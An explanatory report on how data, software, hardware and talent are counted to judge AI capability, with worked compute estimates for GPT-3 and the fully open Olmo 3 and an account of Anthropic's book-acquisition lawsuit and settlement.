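# Data, Software, Hardware and Talent: The Inputs Used to Assess AI Capability

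## The four inputs and what each one does

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants contain one or more such models. Developers use an automatic procedure to adjust the program on a very large amount of text until it predicts well, rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. This requires data for the model to learn from, software that specifies how it learns, hardware that carries out the calculations, and people who can get the other three to work together.

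Governments, investors and researchers count these inputs to judge who can build or run advanced AI. A building full of chips is easier for outsiders to see than a model on a company's private servers, and the chips are in place before the model exists. Whether the count indicates capability, meaning what a finished system can do, depends on what each input contributes and how far one can substitute for another.

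### From raw text to a working model

A model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, which determine how strongly each part of the network passes signals to the next. Training sets them. The model processes text as tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. At each step, the training program has the model predict the next token at every position in a batch of text, measures the error against the real text, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

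GPT-3 is a good example because OpenAI published more about how it was built than most leading developers now publish about their models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a small program to recognise pages that resembled sources they trusted, kept mostly those, and removed near-duplicates. That left 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. They then added Wikipedia, two collections of books and a set of web pages gathered by following links. They showed the model some sources more often than others, so it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but saw less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Preparing the data therefore took a good deal of human judgement and some computing.

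The next step was pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. OpenAI ran it on V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The V100 is a GPU, a kind of processor first developed for computer graphics that performs many simple calculations at once. GPT-3 did not fit in the memory of a single chip, so the engineers divided it among many. The program processed 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, adjusting the model's 175 billion parameters about 100,000 times.

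The paper lists what each of its 31 authors did. Ben Mann and Alec Radford collected and filtered the data. Scott Gray wrote fast low-level programs for the GPUs, and six engineers tuned the clusters so that the largest models would run efficiently. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used measurements on smaller models to guide decisions about size and data. The team also tried to delete passages from the training text that overlapped with the tests they planned to give the model. A bug in the filter let some through, and by the time the team knew, training again would have cost too much and required computing they could not spare.

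Pretraining produces a model that can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. In post-training, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, or grade its answers so that further training can favour the better ones. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program can often do the grading. This stage takes much less computing than pretraining and much more human labour, although developers increasingly replace that labour with synthetic data, which is text generated by other programs. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. After post-training, engineers build the model into a product with an interface, filters and tools such as web search.

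Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the only new data are the user's request and any documents the system looks up. Hardware matters as much as it did in training, because every answer requires new computation. Anyone with the parameters and enough chips can run the model without the training data or the people who built it. This is why releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, makes such a difference.

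### The algorithm and the code that runs it

Software includes both the algorithm and the code that runs it. The algorithm is a mathematical description of the network's structure and the rule for adjusting it. Most leading models use a structure called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention compares each token with others in the text to determine which ones affect its meaning. The code makes particular chips carry out the algorithm, and two teams with the same algorithm and chips can get very different speeds because their code differs.

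Attention shows how large the difference can be. In a standard implementation, the chip compares every token with every other, writes the whole table of results to its main memory, and then reads it back for the next step. Moving the numbers takes longer than calculating them. In *FlashAttention*, Dao and colleagues (2022) split the work into blocks small enough for a much faster memory on the processor itself, so the chip never writes the full table to main memory. The rearranged calculation gives exactly the same result as standard attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of such methods, puts its speed at two to three times that of standard code. Many earlier proposals had approximated attention to reduce the arithmetic, but Dao and colleagues observed that many of them ran no faster in practice, because arithmetic was not the bottleneck.

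Engineers are still finding gains here, though smaller ones. In a September 2026 draft, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) rewrote attention for Nvidia's B200 chip. Their code ran an average of 7.3 percent faster than the fourth version of FlashAttention across 24 test cases, though one of the four kinds of calculation they timed was 1.5 percent slower. Attention is only part of the computation in training, so the saving on a whole training run would be less than 7 percent, but that would still be worth having on a cluster that costs billions.

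### Counting the calculation

Compute is the usual measure of how much calculation a model has taken. It is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. "Compute" can also mean the capacity to calculate, as when a company buys more of it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives two rules of thumb that let an outsider estimate compute from facts that developers often publish.

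To process one token, the network uses each parameter about once: it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training requires a further pass backwards through the network, to work out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N for each training token. With D training tokens:

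- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token read or written

For GPT-3, the first rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Brown and colleagues report. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

The second rule gives 350 billion FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Together, the two rules imply that a model of any size will have used more compute for inference than for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If a model like GPT-3 served all of them, it would reach that total before each had exchanged a thousand words with it.

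This arithmetic underlies the remark in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) that most AI compute goes to inference. The paper cites an estimate of 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business. Bengio and colleagues, however, write that research and development takes up most of what AI companies spend on compute. The two claims probably differ because Sastry and colleagues include search engines, voice recognition and translation services with billions of users, whereas a company whose main business is developing new models spends heavily on the trials and failed attempts that come before a released model. The 6ND rule leaves out these experiments because it gives only the compute for the final training run.

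The rule also needs care with newer models. Some use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a part of the network, and then N should be the number of parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the rule this way to a range of open models. Two of them make an instructive comparison with GPT-3:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
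|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-1.7B has a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more compute to train, because its developers used 120 times as much text. A parameter count is not very informative without the number of training tokens, though news reports used to treat it as a measure of a model's power.

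The rule is also less accurate for long texts, because Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which was small for the models they studied. For GPT-3, with texts of 2,048 tokens, their fuller formula adds a little over 1 percent. But the omitted term grows with the length of the text, and for a network of GPT-3's shape it would equal everything else at about 147,000 tokens. Post-training by trial and error also departs from the rule, because the model has to write the attempts it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 study, counts 8N FLOP for each token of such an attempt, or 10N where developers run a second copy of the model for comparison.

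### Why some lists have three inputs and others four

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that people argued about the pace of AI from models they never wrote down, and proposed some variables for an explicit one. The first two were hardware and software, which he linked in four ways. Faster hardware lets a given algorithm reach a higher level, for instance by making a larger network practical. Better software spreads the work over more machines. An improvement in either can finish the same task sooner. Faster hardware also speeds up the search for better algorithms, because researchers can try more ideas in a given time. Brundage's other variable was human effort, which he suggested measuring in funding or quality-adjusted research years. He mentioned data only in passing, as something that might affect how one judges the state of the art.

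Five years later, in August 2020, Ben Buchanan summarized the field for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, called these three components the AI triad and used GPT-3 as an example of how they combine. The triad listed data as a separate input but left out people. His article for *Foreign Affairs*, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, complained that policy debates focused on data and algorithms and neglected computing power.

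Sastry and colleagues, who wanted to show that governments could oversee AI through its hardware, kept the triad and added the people who "orchestrate" it. They argue that human capital is necessary for each of the other inputs and for the training run itself. Their best evidence is the transformer, whose inventors had about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers, so the advance must have come from something else.

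Other lists include different items. *Core Elements of AI*, UK government guidance from October 2020, lists data, algorithms, platforms and integration. Here, a platform is hardware and the software on it, and integration means fitting the system in with its operators and other machines. CSET itself now describes the foundations of AI as "talent, data and computational power", replacing the algorithms in Buchanan's list with talent.

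Most of this disagreement arises because the lists serve different purposes. Buchanan was describing how a machine learning system works, and a trained model can run without the people who built it. An assessment of which company or country could build the next one has to include people. Anyone can use a published algorithm, yet few teams can train a large model with it, and a list without talent leaves out that difference. Adding talent does cause some double counting. The work of good engineers ends up in the filtered data, the algorithm and the tuned cluster, so an analyst who scores a country on both its researchers and its algorithms partly counts the same work twice.

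Sources also classify code differently. Sastry and colleagues count source code as part of algorithms, while Bengio and colleagues define compute to include software. The simplest convention is to group the algorithm and its code as software, and to use hardware to mean the chips and the buildings, power and wiring that serve them.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress in the most capable AI models, and give a growth rate for each, but not for talent. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic progress, which they measure by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance, has been between twofold and sixfold a year.

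Analysts often multiply compute by the efficiency of the methods that use it and call the product effective compute. On these figures, it grows between 10 and 30 times a year. The width of that range matters because yearly differences compound. Over five years, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency becomes a 32-fold gain, and a sixfold yearly gain becomes one of almost 7,800-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that span a narrower range, from about 2.8 to 4 times, although the highest comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described it as a guess.

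Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much compute by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. If the fivefold annual trend held, the increase would be roughly 3,000 times. The lower forecast works out to growth of about 2.6-fold a year over five years, half the recent pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research group's running estimates of these inputs, still showed training compute growing fivefold a year in November 2026. But it also showed the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter growing only 2.5-fold a year. For single training runs to grow twice as fast as the supply of chips, they must use a larger share of the chips, run for longer or use the chips more efficiently. All three are limited, which makes the lower forecast easier to believe.

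The largest publicly known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's.

### Counting inputs and testing finished models

Measuring what went into a model, or what could go into the next one, can lead to different conclusions about capability than testing how well a model performs set tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, though OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5. Despite their interest in compute, Sastry and colleagues call it only a "high-level proxy" for what a model can do.

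Often a model cannot be tested, though testing looks like the better method when it can be. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a government deciding whether to restrict chip sales, or an investor deciding whether to pay for a data centre, is asking about models two or three years away. Some existing models are also inaccessible to outsiders. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the rules changed in October 2023 the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when its developer announced it publicly. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders still know little about models that companies use only internally. A rival state's models may be even harder to observe, but its chip purchases and its researchers' publications leave traces.

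Tests do not settle the matter either, even when an observer can run them. Some models, including GPT-3, were trained on data that contained the test questions, and most developers do not disclose how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems tend to do better in tests than in real work, where instructions are vague and things go wrong partway through. For models that reason at length before they answer, the score also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, the same model did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it could use more compute for each answer. A tester with a small budget may therefore underrate a model whose owner can afford to run it for longer.

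## Olmo 3: a model whose data, code, computing and team are public

Outsiders usually have to estimate what went into a language model from a few published facts. For Olmo 3, however, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released the training data, code, training logs and copies of the models saved during training along with the finished models in late 2025. Developers call such a model fully open, whereas the maker of an open-weight model may publish little besides the parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the models, and some of the same people later counted the computing that the whole project used.

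Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a "Think" model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" model, which answers directly. The 32-billion-parameter Think model is the strongest.

### From web pages to training text

The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules reduced these to 38.7 billion, about 15 percent of the total. Limits on length alone removed 103 billion, and other rules removed spam, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages in languages other than English. This filtering cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing.

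Many of the survivors were copies, because Common Crawl visits the same sites again and again. The team removed duplicates in three passes:

- A program computed a numerical fingerprint of each document and kept one document per fingerprint. This left 12.8 billion.
- A second program looked for near-copies, such as one article under several different headers, by comparing the short sequences of tokens that documents had in common. It kept the most recent version of each, which left 9.8 billion.
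- A third program searched inside documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred elsewhere, such as menus and other standard text, and deleted the repeats. This removed 14 percent of the text but few whole documents, and left 9.7 billion.

That came to about 8 trillion tokens. The institute's crawler also collected 238 million academic PDFs. It did not bypass paywalls and obeyed websites' instructions not to crawl them, so it could reach only part of the existing text. After removing duplicates, low-quality text and documents with private information, such as bank statements, the team kept a little over 100 million PDFs. It added code and mathematics from collections that others had already cleaned.

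| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion |
| Scientific papers with their formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion |

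The mix leaves out at least two thirds of the web pages and repeats some of the rest. It also repeats the code about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times. The team found these proportions by experiment. It trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions. Models this small do little better than guessing on hard tests, so counting right answers would have shown no difference between the mixes. The team instead used bits per byte, a measure of how improbable a model finds the correct answer:

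- Bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

The team fitted a statistical model to these results to predict the score of any other mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted score that repeated no source more than about four to seven times. When the team tested the resulting mix of web topics on models of 1 billion parameters, the average score improved, though scores fell on 13 of 54 tasks. The team also ranked the pages within each topic by quality, discarded the worst and showed the model the best up to seven times.

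### Later stages, and text written by other models

The team pretrained the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens from this mix, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills, a stage known as midtraining. To test a possible source for midtraining, it trained an existing model further on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web, and compared the result with further training on web text alone. It ran 80 such trials on 25 mathematics sources and kept five of the sources. The team also tested whole mixes. A model trained on a mix that favoured mathematics, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher in mathematics than one trained on the final mix, but almost 8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science.

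More than half of the midtraining text came from language models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote worked reasoning. This stage used few tokens, but it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the team's combined mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents, then extended the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. This lowered the mathematics score to 61.4.

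Post-training had three steps. First, the model learned to imitate about 2.25 million example answers. Most of the reasoning in them came from two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Second, it learned to favour the better answer in each of 200,000 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues found that training the model to imitate more answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse, but training it to favour those same answers over poor ones from a tiny Qwen3 model made it better.

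The last step was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on about 105,000 problems. The model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores each, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a result with the known solution. A second language model judges open-ended conversation. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

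- Advantage of an answer = its score − the average score of the group

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantage is zero and the model can't learn from the group, so the system discards it. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the model scored 66.2 percent after imitation, 70.7 after training on paired answers and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning produced Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 78.1.

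Imitating other models had therefore already given Olmo 3 most of its final performance. An inventory of its inputs that counted only the institute's own chips and staff would miss the computing and research that Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI had put into the models that generated its training data.

### Code, chips and a check of the arithmetic

The institute published separate programs for removing duplicates, pretraining, post-training, testing, and finding test questions in the training data. The network is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. It reduces computation mainly through its attention, which in three out of four layers compares each token only with the 4,096 tokens before it.

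Better code saved a lot of time. The imitation step ran eight times as fast after the team moved it to the program used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model first took about 15 days. After the engineers improved the system, a repeat run took six days and gave similar results. The main bottleneck was generating the answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the larger model, 160 GPUs generated answers and 64 trained the model on them, but those 64 were still idle three quarters of the time.

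The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Pretraining took 9.5 days on half of the cluster and 35 days on all of it. Including the later stages, 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first Think model. At $2 per chip per hour, the full cluster would cost $2.75 million for those 56 days.

These figures can be used to check the 6ND rule against the time the chips ran. Pretraining took about 977,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision the team used, and the team reports reaching 41 percent of that rate.

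- From the model: 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion = 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- From the chips: 977,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 = 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second figure is 35 percent higher, mainly because the chips did not run at 41 percent throughout. At the team's reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the run would have needed only 779,000 GPU-hours. Crashes and restarts took some of the additional hours, and the reported speed dates from the end of the run, after engineers had made improvements. Comparing tokens with one another, which the 6ND rule leaves out, adds about 7 percent for a network of this shape and accounts for most of the remaining difference.

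Over the whole run, the chips performed about 30 percent of the calculations they could have. An analyst who knew only the size of the cluster and the length of the run would have to guess that percentage. The rule itself works well, and by its estimate Olmo 3's pretraining used a little over three times the compute of GPT-3 and less than 1/400 of that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a few months earlier.

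### The people

Ettinger and colleagues are a team of 67, 30 of whom they describe as core contributors. Most work at the Allen Institute, and many of these also hold posts at the University of Washington. Others come from universities such as Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. An appendix lists the team under nine roles, with many people under several. Forty worked on collecting, cleaning, writing or testing data, 23 on evaluation, and only five on setting up and supporting the computing. Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini each appear under six roles.

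Evaluation needed so many people because the team used tests to make nearly all its other choices. Tests also took 10 to 20 percent of the compute while the team was developing post-training. The lists do not give salaries or the time each person spent, so they cannot show what share of the cost went to staff. They also leave out the people elsewhere who built the collections and models the team used.

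### What the final run leaves out

The $2.75 million is the price of carrying out a finished recipe. It excludes the team's work developing that recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) divides all the H100 time behind the Olmo 3 family into final runs and development, which included failed runs, searches for good settings and comparisons of data. Final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82.2 percent of the total. At the same $2 an hour, the whole project would have cost about $16.7 million.

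Development's share varied by stage. It took 68.5 percent of the computing for pretraining, where the final runs are enormous, but 97.5 percent for midtraining, which involves many small trials. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of the institute's models by Morrison and a partly different team, found that development took about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The 82.2 percent figure excludes a further 4.9 million hours that the team spent on AMD chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer, mostly to generate training data. The team counts these hours separately because the chips are too different for their hours to be added together.

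For commercial developers, there are only estimates. Josh You of Epoch AI made one for OpenAI in 2025, using press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The reports put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". He assumed two years, which made the research spending $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. He then estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, a period one quarter later than the spending, to allow for the delay before release. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which he assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The final training runs came to about $500 million, or 10 percent of the research and development total.

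Several of these numbers are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Without the two-year assumption, research and development would be $4 billion and the share would be 12.5 percent. Even if every figure for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, had firmer totals for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu took the estimated FLOP for each released model and converted it into money:

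- Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak reached × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed that pretraining reached 15 to 35 percent of the chips' peak, which includes the roughly 30 percent implied by Olmo 3's figures. They drew the uncertain values at random from their ranges 50,000 times, and their central estimates of the share of spending that went to final runs were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's true share may be lower than estimated because its disclosed spending excludes hardware the company owns.

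Morrison and colleagues note that their result falls within the range for these companies, where 77 to 90 percent of spending went to something other than final runs. The results are only roughly comparable, because the company figures include synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released, and are measured in dollars rather than GPU-hours. Measured in FLOP, the share of final runs would probably be higher, because experiments keep chips less busy. Still, a direct count at a research institute and two kinds of estimate for companies all put final runs below a quarter of the total. The split may have changed since the OpenAI figure was recorded in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

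The distinction affects who can catch up. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, skip many experiments and use more of its compute for final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat experimental compute as a separate input that could limit progress even when training compute is plentiful. They want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference.

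### How good the model is

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think with other models whose parameters are public. K2-V2 is also fully open and has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3.1 Think. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, the institute's previous generation. The scores shown are a selection of the results, in percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | K2-V2 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
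|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 0.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 10.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 36.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 57.7 | 36.4 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 37.2 |

Olmo 3.1 comes close to Qwen3 overall, though it was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. It is better at mathematics and worse at science and programming. Its large lead on a test of following precise instructions is somewhat weaker evidence of ability, because the team trained it partly on exercises made to accompany that test.

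OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are the same size, but OLMo 2 had more pretraining, 6.5 trillion tokens against 5.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, OLMo 2 took about 18 percent more compute to pretrain, yet it could solve almost none of the competition problems. Before post-training, the gap on the combined mathematics tests was modest, with OLMo 2 scoring 53.9 and Olmo 3 scoring 61.9. Most of the later difference must come from post-training and from the thousands of tokens of reasoning that Olmo 3 writes before it answers, and a count of pretraining compute includes neither.

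It is harder to estimate how far Olmo 3 was behind the best closed models of late 2025, because the team compared it with open ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts open models that can run on a personal computer less than a year behind the frontier. A model with 32 billion parameters can run on a powerful personal computer if the parameters are compressed, and Olmo 3 was close to the best of that size. A lag of about a year is therefore a reasonable guess, though it would be longer in science than in mathematics.

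### What an outsider can reproduce

Someone with about a thousand H100s could run the published code on the published data and expect a model much like Olmo 3. This would cost closer to $3 million than $17 million, because the institute has already paid for the experiments. An outsider with less money can start from one of the saved copies and change a single stage. The data also allow checks that are impossible with most models. Ettinger and colleagues found complete sets of test questions in collections that many developers use, and retrained the model without those questions to see which scores had been too high. Some scores fell, but the score on one set of school mathematics problems rose.

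The copy would not be exact, because the published mixes are reconstructions of the model's training data and chance also affects the result. The team ran midtraining twice on the same data in a different order, and the two models' mathematics scores differed by 1.4 points. Averaging their parameters produced a third model that beat both. The team also made some choices by informal "vibe tests", in which people read a model's answers and judged them, and another group might choose differently. That group would also have the results of the experiments but not the experience of running them. This experience matters most when something goes wrong or when the group wants to build a different model.

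The recipe also doesn't show how to build a much larger model. Its proportions suit a budget of about 6 trillion tokens, which already involves going through the code three times. Ten times that budget would require going through the whole collection of 9.3 trillion tokens more than six times, and the team cites evidence that repeating text more than a few times adds little.

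## Data: Anthropic's book collection and the supply of text

Books are an obvious source for a developer that wants more or better text than the open web provides. A lawsuit by three authors against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the company's search for such text public. Judge William Alsup set out the facts in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

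### How Anthropic got its books

Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who had gathered text for GPT-3 at OpenAI, downloaded a collection called Books3 in early 2021, within weeks of the company's start. He knew that its 196,640 books were pirated. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

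Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Literary Hub quotes one proposal to scanning firms for 500,000 to two million books in six months. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes The Washington Post's report that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year to acquire and scan millions of books, which works out to roughly $10 a book.

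Anthropic's engineers trained models on subsets of the collection, not all of it, and compared the effects of using more books, fewer books and different books. They came to prefer well-written ones. Alsup accepted that the company could have trained its models without any books, but it would then have had to pay writers to produce good examples, pay engineers to improve bad ones, and pay for the electricity used in more rounds of training.

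The books mattered more for their quality than their quantity. A 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens, so seven million pirated copies of that length, including duplicates, would contain about 840 billion tokens. That is a little over 2 percent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

### What the ruling allowed

American law permits some copying without the owner's permission, under a rule called fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. Alsup applied this test separately to three kinds of copy, and reached three results:

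- Copying books to train a model was fair use. He thought the purpose very different from that of the books themselves, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given its users any infringing text.
- Scanning a purchased book was fair use too, because the digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic owned and then destroyed.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even if some of them later went into training. Buying the same book afterwards would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

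The authors also argued that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would do the same. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge on the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case but called the comparison a poor one, and suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm might often win. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling before the parties settled, so other judges are free to disagree with it. Alsup also did not decide what would happen if a model's output infringed.

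### What the settlement cost

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies. US law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and the class he certified covered 482,460 works. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts Anthropic's theoretical liability above $70 billion. The company agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By then, claims covered 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent.

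The number of works is much smaller than seven million partly because the pirate libraries held several copies of many books. The class also left out any book without a standard book number or a timely US copyright registration.

The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that $3,127.28 remained for each claimed work after legal fees and costs, a figure quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). By default, authors split this equally with any publisher that still holds rights. Two groups of lawyers have appealed over fees, and one class member has appealed over the settlement's terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who left the class have sued separately. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced a first payment of about 70 percent for the week of November 23, 2026, with the rest to follow Anthropic's last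 deposit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that payments began arriving that week at $2,203.56 per work, about 70 percent of Milan's figure.

The $3,000 is the cost of having pirated a book, not the market price of a licence to train on one. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the law firms representing the authors, explains that the deal covers only past acts and gives no permission for future training. Anthropic also had to destroy the downloaded files. The $3,000 is a few hundred times what the company later paid to buy and scan a book, and the total payment is about 90 times the estimated $16.7 million cost of all the H100 computing behind Olmo 3.

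### What more text does to a model

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models and only a little on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

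- Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on infinite text would still have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second and third terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text, respectively.

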